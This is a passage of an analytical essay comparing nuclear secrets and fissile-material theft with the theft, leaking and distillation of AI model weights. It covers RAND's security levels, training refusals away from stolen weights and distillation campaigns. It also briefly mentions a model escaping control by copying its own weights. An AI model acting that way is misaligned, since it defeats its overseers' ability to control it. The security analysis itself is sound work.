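Livermore's early history is one test of how far documents can take a new team. When the laboratory opened in 1952, staff with the right clearances could read whatever Los Alamos had written. Its first two bombs failed the following spring, one so badly that it left its tower standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so the failures don't show that it would have failed to copy an existing design. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that the first tests in other countries all seem to have worked, which is awkward for their argument.

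Those countries did take a long time to get there. The dates below come from the chronology that MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled.

| Country | Start of full programme | First test | Help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | British theoretical studies |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Fuchs's description of the American bomb, and other stolen papers |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
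| France | 1955 | 1960 | Scientists who had helped to produce fissile material, but not to design weapons, in the Manhattan Project |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training, a reactor and plans for a uranium plant, plus some shredded but legible papers that Soviet advisers left behind |

Britain had the best start of the later four. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory that they hoped would spare them most of the labour. Fuchs was especially helpful because spying for the Soviet Union had given him an outstanding memory of what the laboratory did. In 1944 planners expected a post-war atomic research establishment to employ fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. It had also twice changed the design it set out to copy.

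These dates cover both designing a weapon and producing the material for it, so they cannot show how long design alone would take. The later programmes may also have had less money or urgency. Britain's weapons team, for instance, had to compete with other parts of the government for skilled staff.

To build a nuclear weapon, Iraq searched the published literature thoroughly from the mid-1970s and bought specialised machinery and computer programs, much of it from Western companies. Inspectors who examined the programme after the 1991 Gulf War found at least five weapon designs. Each improved on the last, but a leading American designer judged them all primitive, and one inspector suggested that the planned bomb might go off if it fell off a desk. A shortage of skilled people had held back both uranium enrichment and weapon design. The shortage only partly explains Iraq's limited progress,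 because Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and forced the programme onto the harder uranium route.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could, in a qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. If all design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, the people with the necessary skills would die without passing them on. A government that later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it, even with the old drawings and a few surviving parts. This would be easier than it was for the Manhattan Project, because the government would know that a bomb was possible and could recruit people with related skills from nuclear power stations and conventional explosives work. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without necessarily stopping them.

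The claim is convincing in that modest form, though some of the testimony behind it deserves less weight. Most of the designers had worked on highly sophisticated weapons, and simpler ones tolerate more error. A nuclear test ban was also under discussion at the time, which gave its opponents a reason to say that calculation could never replace testing. But the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to.

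### Khan's centrifuges and Libya's purchases

Fuchs is remembered for describing the weapon, but Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took plans for enriching uranium. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a firm that did engineering work for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. These fast-spinning machines do the job far more cheaply than the wartime plants did. Khan left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts.

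That knowledge covered the most expensive step in making a uranium bomb and came with a list of what to buy. Pakistan still did not produce highly enriched uranium until the 1980s. According to American officials quoted by MacKenzie, China also gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb it had tested successfully in 1966, but Pakistani engineers took several years to master part of it. One official remarked that having a "cookbook design" doesn't mean the first attempt will work.

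From the late 1980s, Khan and a network of middlemen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya wanted to buy nearly everything. From 1997 it received 20 complete centrifuges of an old type and most of the parts for about 200 more, and it later ordered 10,000 of a better type. The network also supplied drawings of a bomb. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and that December Libya announced it would give up the programme. Inspectors found large stocks of parts and a few assembled machines. Libya had not enriched any uranium or started to build anything from the drawings.

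In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists institutions that can manage a large construction project among the things a country needs for a bomb, along with materials, scientists and money. Libya had the money, but its programme ended with an interception and a political decision before anyone could see whether the 10,000 machines would have worked, so it doesn't clearly show that purchased technology fails. Iran bought from the same network and eventually enriched uranium on a large scale, but this took about twenty years, even though Iran had many more engineers than Libya. What the network sold made building easier, but how much easier depended on the engineers the buyer already had.

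### Stolen material

A thief with enough fissile material would not need an enrichment plant or a reactor. The main public record of such thefts is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, where participating states report the theft, loss, smuggling or improper disposal of nuclear and other radioactive material.

Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 such incidents from 1993 to 2025. Only 359 of them, nearly 8 per cent, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that another 3,147 probably had no such connection, which leaves 1,120 that nobody could classify. Most of the stolen or missing items were radioactive sources from industrial or medical equipment, which thieves may take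 for their resale or scrap value. Such a source can injure people or contaminate a building, but it cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

Cases involving the ingredients of a bomb are much rarer. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* puts the total since 1993 at 3,686 incidents, of which 290 involved trafficking or malicious intent. Of those 290, 12 included enriched uranium and two included plutonium, together about 5 per cent of the suspicious cases and less than half a per cent of all incidents. Even these figures may overstate the danger, because uranium enriched for a power station is unsuitable for a weapon.

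IAEA (2025) announced that states reported 147 incidents in 2024, three of them probably related to trafficking or malicious use. The figure rose to 236 in 2025. The Egyptian report *55% من سرقات المواد النووية منذ عام 1993 حدثت أثناء النقل* (Shorouk News, 2026) says that experts attribute the rise to states reporting old incidents late. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA considers confirmed trafficking still rare and mostly opportunistic, with people trying to make money from small quantities. A few cases have been better organised. More than half of all reported thefts since 1993 happened in transit, and over the past decade the share was close to 70 per cent.

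All these figures depend on what governments notice and voluntarily report, so a careful country with good detectors may report more incidents than a negligent one. The IAEA publishes only totals, so a journalist who wanted the British figure had to get it from the Home Office, which gave eight incidents in ten years (Pashby, 2026, *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015*). The classification also depends on the states' own accounts. According to the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, an incident counts as undetermined when the state has supplied too little information to classify it.

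In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a nuclear research institute near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by taking home a little at a time, and the institute did not notice. Police found the uranium by chance when they arrested him along with some acquaintances who had stolen batteries. He had far too little for a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima, and he had no buyer. But someone else could have stolen uranium the same way without being caught.

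Experts disagree about how much work would remain for a group that did get enough material. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that such a group could make a crude bomb with readily available equipment and knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that he later co-authored a less alarming analysis, which still considered a terrorist bomb possible but put more emphasis on the range of specialists it would require. As far as anyone knows, nobody has tried. The Nth Country Experiment doesn't settle the question, because its physicists didn't build a bomb.

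### Finished weapons

Someone who stole a complete warhead would have the least left to do, because all the costly work of making it would already be done. The thief would still have to move and hide the weapon during a search that would surely be enormous, and many warheads have coded locks that prevent unauthorised use.

There is also less evidence for the theft of a complete weapon than for any other nuclear theft. Aircraft and submarines have lost nuclear weapons in accidents, and some of those weapons remain on the seabed. In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a former head of Russia's Security Council, said that Russia could not account for dozens of suitcase-sized bombs. Russian officials denied it, and no such bomb has turned up. A government that lost a warhead might well try to hide it, so the lack of a confirmed case does not prove that none has been stolen. Still, a thief would presumably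 have wanted to use the weapon, sell it or make threats with it, and no such use, sale or threat has come to light in eight decades.

Governments have been nearly as reluctant to hand over a finished bomb. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the Soviet Union promised China a prototype in 1957 but then broke its promise. China had to build its own, with the help of Soviet experts whom their Chinese colleagues remembered as "mute monks who would read but not speak".

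### How much time secrecy bought

Leó Szilárd was worried about leaks before there was anything to steal. After news of fission spread in January 1939, he tried to persuade the few physicists who might think of a chain reaction to keep quiet about it. He persuaded Enrico Fermi in America, but a French team did not cooperate and published its results in March and April. That was enough to defeat the plan, and by the end of April Germany had started a secret project. Ord's account of these events helps to explain why Grace found the results of Szilárd's campaign so modest.

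Szilard had more success later, when he stopped Fermi from publishing his finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and never discovered their mistake, so they had to rely on heavy water, which was very hard to obtain. But secrecy alone did not keep the correct result from them. Soviet physicists had published it in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem to have missed it.

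Secrecy could also reveal information. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists were disappearing from the journals. After the war they compared two editions of the official American history sentence by sentence, and learned from one deletion which technical problem the censors wanted to hide. Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was that a bomb could be made. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed it, and the Soviet programme expanded immediately. An AI company reveals the equivalent secret whenever it releases a new model. According to Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose study Hatz summarises, secrecy also has political drawbacks: it can badly damage an organisation's own deliberations and undermine the trust that cooperation needs.

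Ord argues that even a developer with security as good as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough. He advises against postponing AI safety research because he thinks secrecy would give a leader so little time.

Ord's own chronology supports the lower figure better than the upper one. British scientists finished their main report on the feasibility of a bomb in July 1941, and a summary reached the Soviet Union in September. But American scientists worked out in May 1940 that plutonium should be usable in a bomb, and Soviet scientists did not learn of this until nearly three years later. The estimate also comes from a single spying campaign with unusual advantages. Many educated people in the West sympathised with communism, and the Soviet Union was a wartime ally, so its recruiters could appeal to the good of the world and rarely had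 to offer money. Ord partly accepts this objection, but he suspects that a belief in open technology might move people to leak AI secrets in much the same way.

Spies had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb by October 1945, but it did not test its own until August 1949. If spying saved it one or two years, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six. The monopoly lasted as long as it did mostly because the Soviet Union still had to assemble reactors, plants, uranium and trained people, which spies could not supply.

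Whether an AI leader has the same protection depends on what its rivals have already built. A competitor with plenty of chips could use a stolen idea quickly, like a country whose enrichment plants are already running, and Ord's conclusion holds in that case. A competitor short of chips would first have to get more, so the leader would keep some of its advantage even if every idea leaked. That advantage may be small, since China's best models are only about half a year behind America's despite its much smaller supply of computing power. Ord's advice against postponing safety research is therefore sound, though leaks are only one reason a lead may be short.

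When Klaus Fuchs spied on the Manhattan Project, he could give the Soviet Union a description of the bomb but not the plutonium that Hanford had produced. A thief who copies a language model's weights, however, takes the finished product of the training run.

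## What a thief gets from a model's weights

A model's weights are the result of everything its developer spends on chips, training data, staff and research. That was one reason RAND, an American research organisation, focused on weights in its 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft. Somebody producing the same weights independently would need all of those resources, whereas a thief needs only enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into.

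A thief who has the weights must still run the model and know its architecture, but neither requirement is much of an obstacle. A RAND report put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, because many employees have to know it and an engineer can memorise it. A thief may even be able to work it out from the weights file. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs the RAND centre that produced the report, added that the thief would need to understand some machine learning, but he called all this "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights.

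He estimated that stealing a model saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars. That was high for a single training run at the time, if Cottier and his colleagues are right that training GPT-4 cost about $40 million, but it is reasonable for a newer model such as Grok 4.

Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model but may have little idea how to make one. Soviet scientists were in the opposite position, with Klaus Fuchs's description of the bomb but no industry to build it.

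| What the thief takes | What the thief then has | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Papers describing a bomb | A design, and warnings about dead ends | Uranium, reactors, factories and trained people |
| Highly enriched uranium | The costliest ingredient | A design, people who can make the weapon and, in every known case, more uranium |
| A finished warhead | One weapon | A way past any coded lock, and any means of making a second |
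| A file of weights | A working model, in as many copies as the thief likes | Chips to run it on, and the means of training a better one |

The file is a finished product, but to use it as a weapon, somebody still has to do something harmful with the text and computer code the model produces.

### Downloading Kimi K3

A public model gives an idea of how long it would take to copy a model's weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3*, the company's page that accompanies the files. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 2.8 terabytes. A byte is eight bits, so a connection that carries a billion bits (a gigabit) per second would copy them in 22,400 seconds, or a little over six hours.

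The actual Kimi K3 file is smaller. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave its size as 1.56 terabytes, and Hyperstack, which rents out computing power, measured almost exactly that when it downloaded the model. Moonshot AI stores the weights in a format that uses four bits, or half a byte, for each number, which accounts for about 1.4 terabytes. The rest is probably scaling factors that the format requires and parts of the model that need more precision. The download takes about three and a half hours at a gigabit per second. The engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 drives of training data could have brought a model of this size home on one portable hard drive.

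Running a single copy takes expensive equipment, though far less than training does. AMD ran K3 on eight of its own AI chips. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on Hugging Face, describes a setup of two servers with 16 of Nvidia's older H200 chips, whose sale to China Amodei called crazy. Someone without chips can rent them. Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour at its rate for spare capacity, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use.

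The cost of training K3 is harder to estimate. Press reports said that an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, cost Moonshot AI $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that this was not an official number and that the cost was hard to quantify because so much of it went to research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). Even $4.6 million would rent Hyperstack's hardware for eight years, and the $490 million that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4 would rent it for more than eight hundred.

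Moonshot AI published the file, so anyone could download it without getting past any defences, and the three and a half hours is only the time the copying takes. In a real theft, the hard part would be reaching the file.

### Using a model without its developer

A customer of ChatGPT or Claude sends requests to the company's computers. The company can refuse the requests, log them and close the account. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Someone who has the weights can run the model on private machines, where the developer can't see the requests.

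Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. This training is part of the weights, so the thief gets it too, but Nevo pointed out that whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards are "effectively meaningless" in a model that people can take home. He was talking about open-weight models, but the same applies to stolen ones.

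For someone who wants to misuse a model, most of the benefit of stealing it may be escaping the limits that the company sets on its use. Anyone with a bank card can already use most of the best models within those limits.

### What the file leaves out

Anyone may download K3, but nobody can make another K3 from the download. Nvidia, which also offers K3 to its customers, lists the size of the model's training data and Moonshot AI's method of collecting it as undisclosed. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, Banerjee argues that stolen weights reveal little about how the developer works beyond the architecture. He allows, however, that a thief might recover some of a company's secrets by questioning a model trained on its internal documents. A reader of the post doubted that the training data would contain such secrets, but thought a thief might learn something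 about the data from the weights.

Banerjee also observes that an attacker who could reach the weights has probably already taken many of the company's research secrets. So even though the weights file doesn't contain the recipe, that may be little comfort after an actual break-in.

The thief doesn't get the staff either. Lacking their knowledge matters less than it did for the Soviet bomb designers, because nobody has to repeat a training run to use its result. For most purposes, the file already contains what the staff's tacit knowledge produced, but the thief would need the knowledge itself to build a successor. Without it, the stolen model gradually falls behind, although the thief can use it as a research assistant and can train it further on new data, which is much cheaper than starting again.

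Large-scale use is also out of reach for most thieves. Hyperstack notes that Moonshot AI recommends running K3, its open-weight model, on groups of 64 or more chips for efficiency, and a popular service needs many such groups. Banerjee thinks that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. Companies that do have the chips can compete quickly. On the day Moonshot AI released K3, seven providers were already selling access, most of them at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. RAND's estimate works out at less than $5 per million tokens, so a single query costs very little, but serving a whole country would be expensive.

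A shortage of chips therefore hampers some thieves much more than others. A government that wanted to use a stolen model across its economy, or to run thousands of copies to do research, would need data centres. A group with one harmful project might need only 16 chips for a few months, which smugglers could easily supply. Export controls on chips can limit what China would gain from a theft, but they do very little to hinder such a group.

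### What a stolen model is worth

Banerjee suggests that a state might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model's weights, then gives reasons to doubt it. The main one is that the best open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind, in which case a buyer could wait and save the money. He doesn't mention a second problem, which is that someone who sells a file still has a copy, while a smuggler who sells plutonium no longer has it. Nobody can be sure of owning the only stolen copy of the weights, and every buyer can resell them in competition with the original seller.

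When asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next one comes out, Nevo said it depends on the purpose of the theft. In a contest between countries, the model does lose value, although it might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. For misuse, he thought the newer release hardly mattered, because a model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

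He is right about that, but he is talking about newer closed models, and Banerjee's doubt is about open ones. If an open model can already help with the same terrible thing, a thief gains nothing by stealing a closed one. If the first open model that can help is six months away, the thief gains six months. A patient group would probably wait for the open model, but those months could be very valuable to a group in a hurry. Losing them could hurt the people who would have used them to prepare defences.

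Another alternative to theft is distillation, which means querying a model and training a second model on its answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Distillation of this kind yields an imperfect copy, but it doesn't require a break-in.

Outsiders cannot query a model that its developer has not released, and no open model matches it yet. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing such a model if it greatly speeds up AI research, and perhaps less if it doesn't. He imagines an internal OpenAI model that makes research five times as fast, which a lagging country could steal and use to overtake its rivals. The thief would probably get less than the full benefit, because AI research also depends on experiments that need a lot of compute, and a faster researcher still has to wait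 for them to finish. Even so, the models most worth guarding are probably ones the public doesn't know about.

Activists who believe in open technology could steal a model and publish it, which would give it to every group that was unable to steal it. Banerjee thinks a government would be much less likely to do this, because publication would cause a diplomatic row and the developer could prove that the model was its own, for instance by having trained it to respond to a secret passphrase. He also lists a thief with no counterpart in nuclear history, a model that escapes its developer's control by copying its own weights to other computers.

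### Leaks, and thefts that nobody has confirmed

By 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. The first was LLaMA, which Meta made available to approved researchers in February 2023. Somebody posted the weights online within about a week. In the second case, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that a model circulating online was the company's own, and blamed an employee of an early customer for the leak.

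In both cases, people the company had given access to leaked the weights, so neither case is much evidence of how hard it is to break into a laboratory. Both do show that a leak is permanent, since neither company could recall the copies. No catastrophe followed, but that is weak reassurance about today's models, because LLaMA and the Mistral model were much less capable than K3, which anyone can now download legally.

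Confirmed thefts by outsiders are rarer still. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper, contrasts the many reported cases of distillation with the few known thefts of weights. It covers letters that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, sent on 30 September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead with one click.

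Khanna's warning about China is overstated. A single theft would give China one model, but not the American chips or the staff needed to build the next one. The lead it would erase is already only about half a year. His warning about a hostile group is more plausible, provided the model could help such a group do something that no open model could.

The short list of known thefts has at least two explanations besides good security. Some victims may not know about the theft. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access to their targets, according to Nevo. Other victims may know and keep quiet because disclosure would damage their reputations. The IAEA's database of nuclear incidents has similar gaps, but weights have no such database, and Khanna was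 in effect asking five companies for the beginnings of one.

More incidents came to light in the weeks after he wrote. Fireworks, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a well-known criminal group interested in money carried out the first. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that those intruders reached partly built models in some cases. Fireworks provides infrastructure for other firms and does not compete at the frontier, so the models were probably of modest value. But weights are also stored on suppliers' computers, and a supplier's security may be worse than the developer's.

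That autumn a team of friendly hackers also got into Anthropic's Slack, the chat system its staff use for much of their work, through weaknesses in other companies' products. In the AI newsletter *AI #192*, Zvi called it the scariest hack of the week. A chat system is much more likely to contain research ideas than a terabyte of weights, so a malicious intruder might have come away with something more like Fuchs's papers than a finished model.

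### How hard the file is to protect

RAND's study is the most systematic public attempt to work out what it would take to protect weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers into five categories by skill and resources, from amateurs to the most capable states, and listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at the weights. They included a method if there was evidence that it had worked in the real world, or if several experts said such evidence existed but was secret. They also included a few new methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely to work.

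The experts estimated how feasible each method would be for each category of attacker, and revised the scores in several rounds and at workshops. The report then set out five security levels, each a set of measures meant to stop one category of attacker. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. Many of the experts work for the companies whose security was in question. But they had seen defences from the inside, and the report notes where they disagreed most.

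One of Nevo's examples shows why staff are such a problem. In it, 50 employees can copy the weights, and the chief executive is 98 per cent sure that each one is trustworthy. If each employee's honesty is independent of the others', the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could be that sure of 50 people, since a thief might bribe or threaten them. The 98 per cent is invented, but the calculation is a strong argument for letting few employees copy the weights. With five employees instead of 50, the chance that all are trustworthy rises to about 90 per cent.

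Some people conclude from this that companies cannot keep a determined state out, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. Miles Brundage takes their case seriously in his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He notes that Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz despite its defences, in an operation that reportedly cost about a billion dollars. Strict security also slows research, and a company that halved its pace to protect its secrets would soon fall behind, because its closest competitors are only months away.

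He still thinks companies can protect the weights if they accept that they will lose many of their ideas. Somebody can remember an algorithm and pass it on in a sentence or two. Fuchs remembered enough to help reconstruct a bomb design for the British, but no spy could memorise a model. Writing out K3's 2.8 trillion numbers at one a second would take nearly 90,000 years. Hardly anyone needs to copy the weights, since even the company's researchers can nearly always work by sending the model requests and reading its replies. A data centre could therefore let text in and out but strictly limit how fast any data leaves. At ten megabits per second, for example, copying K3 would take two weeks instead of three and a half hours, giving the guards much more time to notice.

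Nobody has stolen a nuclear warhead and set it off in New York, because governments have spent billions of dollars guarding warheads while keeping them ready for use. Brundage argues that this makes building a weapon more sensible for most actors than trying to steal one. He hopes that good design can likewise make model weights cost more to steal than to recreate.

The comparison is more helpful about cost than about practice. Warheads sit in a limited number of guarded places and are almost never used, whereas a popular model answers questions all day for people around the world. Brundage anticipates this objection and offers another precedent, the secret keys behind secure internet payments. Companies routinely keep the most important of these safe even though billions of people depend on them. But a key fits inside a single tamper-resistant device, while a model fills many chips, often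 in several data centres. Confidential computing, which is meant to protect data even while a chip is working on it, might solve this problem. Brundage concedes that the versions available when he wrote could not handle the largest models and had not been tested enough against serious attackers.

Brundage's target is also stricter than most models need. Once stealing a model is harder than extracting a copy or waiting for an open one, a sensible thief will do one of those instead, and further security achieves little. Neither alternative is available for an unreleased model, so it makes sense to keep adding protection for much longer. This fits his advice to reserve the strictest measures for a few systems and leave the rest easy to use.

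Companies have made fairly modest claims about their security. Brundage wrote in 2025 that some admitted they could not yet stop the most sophisticated states and others did not even aim to. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger security for the weights, designed to stop criminal gangs and most insiders but not a state programme that targeted the company specifically. On RAND's scale, this is meant to protect against mid-range attackers. Outsiders have few ways to check whether a company achieves even that.

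### The security case for a government project

If companies cannot keep states out, perhaps the government should do the work itself. The congressional commission that called for a new Manhattan Project in 2024 mainly wanted to win a race with China, but other supporters of the idea have emphasized security more. The best known, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued in his long 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the leading laboratories were practically handing their secrets to China and that only the government could protect them from foreign intelligence services.

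Unlike a company, a government can share secret intelligence about who is planning an attack and put soldiers around a data centre. It can also investigate employees more thoroughly. Brundage wants some of the same measures at the most sensitive sites, including armed guards and close inspection of every cable. Khanna, too, was worried that national security had come to depend on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies.

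But the government's own security record is mixed. Chinese hackers stole millions of applications for security clearances from the federal Office of Personnel Management. The SolarWinds hackers got into the Pentagon and the departments of State, Treasury and Homeland Security. The original Manhattan Project, despite military security and a wartime budget, lost its most important ideas to a handful of spies. It did much better at keeping its plutonium, and a project that set out to protect only weights might do equally well. But that would make the case for moving all the research under government control much weaker, since the ideas would probably leak anyway.

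Staffing would be another difficulty. Brundage thinks requiring security clearances for everyone at the leading American companies would be unworkable, because so many of their essential people are not citizens. The Manhattan Project also depended on foreigners, including Enrico Fermi and the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs.

Brundage prefers a smaller role for the state. Governments would pay for research on protecting weights, test the results and share them, as countries with well-guarded nuclear weapons have helped others to secure theirs. Companies would go on doing the research. This would bring much of the security benefit of nationalising the industry without the upheaval. However, it relies on companies to adopt measures that slow them down, and some would do so only if the law required it. Neither arrangement would protect a released model from a customer who copies it by asking it questions,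 which doesn't require access to the weights.

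## Copying a model by querying it

In distillation, a rival buys millions of a model's answers and uses them to train its own model. Bomb-makers have never had an exact equivalent, though India's first nuclear test, in 1974, depended on something similar.

### How one model learns from another

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student". The student's developer collects prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as finding mistakes in code, sends them to the teacher, and keeps the good replies. It then trains the student to predict those replies token by token, just as developers train any language model on ordinary text.

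During this training, the software reduces a penalty, usually −log p for each token, where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 2.3 if the student gave that token a 10 per cent chance, and about 0.1 if it gave 90 per cent. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions as the teacher would, even ones nobody asked the teacher.

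Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces the method to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Helen Toner runs a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In the Google version, the student model learned from the probability the teacher model gave every possible label, so it could also learn from a photograph of a dog that dogs look more like wolves than like cars. A chatbot's customers usually see only the words the model produces, which contain less information than those probabilities.

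Recent models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is valuable training data because it contains the steps as well as the result. OpenAI hides the full reasoning and shows customers a summary. A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers or write exercises for the student. Both are useful in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

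### What the student's developer must already have

Distillation cannot copy a whole model, as Toner told the senators. It lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, mainly by supplying data. A few million worked answers will not help the student model much unless it has already been through the main stage of training.

Nathan Lambert has helped build Olmo, a family of open models, at the research institute Ai2. He writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers use distilled answers mostly in an early stage called supervised fine-tuning, with sets of around a million prompts. He says that reaching the level of a model such as Kimi K3 then takes an enormous amount of work, including making and filtering more data and a lot of reinforcement learning.

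Most of this work requires chips. The queries run on the teacher's computers, so a company with few chips can still collect answers, but it has to train the student on its own or rented hardware. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues from this that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because a shortage of chips limits how much a rival can extract and use. Anthropic has long supported the controls, and it also concedes that distillation undermines them by helping rivals catch up. Both points are right, because a developer that distills still needs chips but can get more out of the ones it has.

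Someone who distills a model, unlike someone who steals its weights, gets only the answers that the company's safeguards let through. This makes distillation a poor way to acquire a skill that the teacher model refuses to demonstrate. But OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a note of 20 November 2026, warns that a student model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may pick up skills that also work for attacks. The student also doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards, so it may help with requests that the teacher would have refused.

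### A common practice

Distillation is also an ordinary research method. Toner notes that Google makes its cheap, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling the larger Gemini models, and that academics distil commercial models with little objection as long as they aren't building a competitor. OpenAI sells distillation tools, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, found that developers widely used the technique in the later training of that year's frontier models.

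Developers disagree about when distillation becomes illegitimate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, separates authorised from adversarial distillation, but both use the same technique. *The distillation panic*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls the use of closed commercial models as teachers a long-standing grey area. It points out that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, that the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI revealed xAI had been distilling from OpenAI, and that Olmo learned from a mixture of open and closed models. Those teachers may partly explain Olmo's ability to match much larger models.

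### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told members of the House select committee on China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, Defense One (2026) reports. Anthropic followed on 23 February by accusing three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

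Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach, and Anthropic recognised the campaigns by the repetition across accounts. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its queries to that model within 24 hours.

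The White House made the same charge in a memo of 23 April, the day after Toner testified. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He named no companies. Open Magazine's *White House Warns of Chinese 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns to Steal US AI Capabilities* reports that the White House also conceded in the memo that the copies may not fully match the originals, although they can appear competitive on some benchmarks, and that distillation is a recognised way to make smaller models. In July, the administration accused Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's work while defending open-weight models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

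On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory that named six companies. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The right-hand column below follows the summary in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

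| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted by February | What the agencies alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Extraction of reasoning and of data for reinforcement learning |
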